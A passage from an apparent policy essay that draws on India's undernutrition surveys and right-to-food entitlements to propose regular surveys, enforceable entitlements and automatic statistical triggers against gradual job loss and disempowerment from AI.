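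Finally, many people want the technology that causes the harm. Chin notes that gradual loss of control is difficult to manage at its source because capable AI is largely desirable, and so puts more weight on how society adopts AI and on meeting people's basic needs. Governments can sometimes remove the source of a slow harm, as another of Chin's examples shows. In 1974 scientists proposed that chemicals used in refrigerators might destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, whereas replacing today's AI systems with others that did the same work would still displace the same workers.

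### Surveys, entitlements and automatic triggers

The case for regular surveys applies best to AI, because it does not depend on American politics resembling India's. Without the national health surveys, nobody could have shown that stunting was falling while wasting was not. But India went ten years between two of them, and a gap that long could leave most of the change from AI unmeasured.

American statistics are not yet adequate for tracking slow harms from AI. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labour data can miss jobs created by new technologies. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, examines which federal data collections could provide information on AI at work. Changes in the growth standard and the anaemia test made India's trends hard to follow,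 which suggests asking the same questions about AI on a fixed schedule. An agency with no stake in the answers should ask them, and should start soon, because nobody can later measure conditions from before AI spread.

Surveys do much less to make governments act. India's government had good figures on undernutrition for years but did little about it.

It is less certain that enforceable entitlements would work for AI, but they address that weakness. The right-to-food campaign succeeded by demanding things whose delivery is easy to check, such as school lunches. An equivalent for AI might be the right to have a human official reconsider an automated decision within 30 days, or a guaranteed job or training place after six months of looking for work. Applicants could then point to a missed deadline and the office responsible. Existing American law leaves a gap for graduates who have never been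 hired, because unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings.

Entitlements also have the limits they had in India. They favour what officials can count, and a government can weaken a guarantee while appearing to extend it, as India did when it replaced the rural jobs law. A guaranteed income or job would protect people from poverty, but would not by itself preserve their influence over governments that no longer needed their work.

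A survey result could automatically trigger an entitlement. American workers can already draw extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment in their state passes certain levels. Congress could set a similar rule that opens training places or public jobs when young people's employment falls below a chosen level. Bihar's delayed declaration is a good reason to have a published statistic trigger the help, rather than a minister's decision. This could work for jobs even if nobody could prove that AI caused the decline, because the employment statistics already exist. Researchers would have to agree on how to measure disempowerment before a similar rule could cover it.
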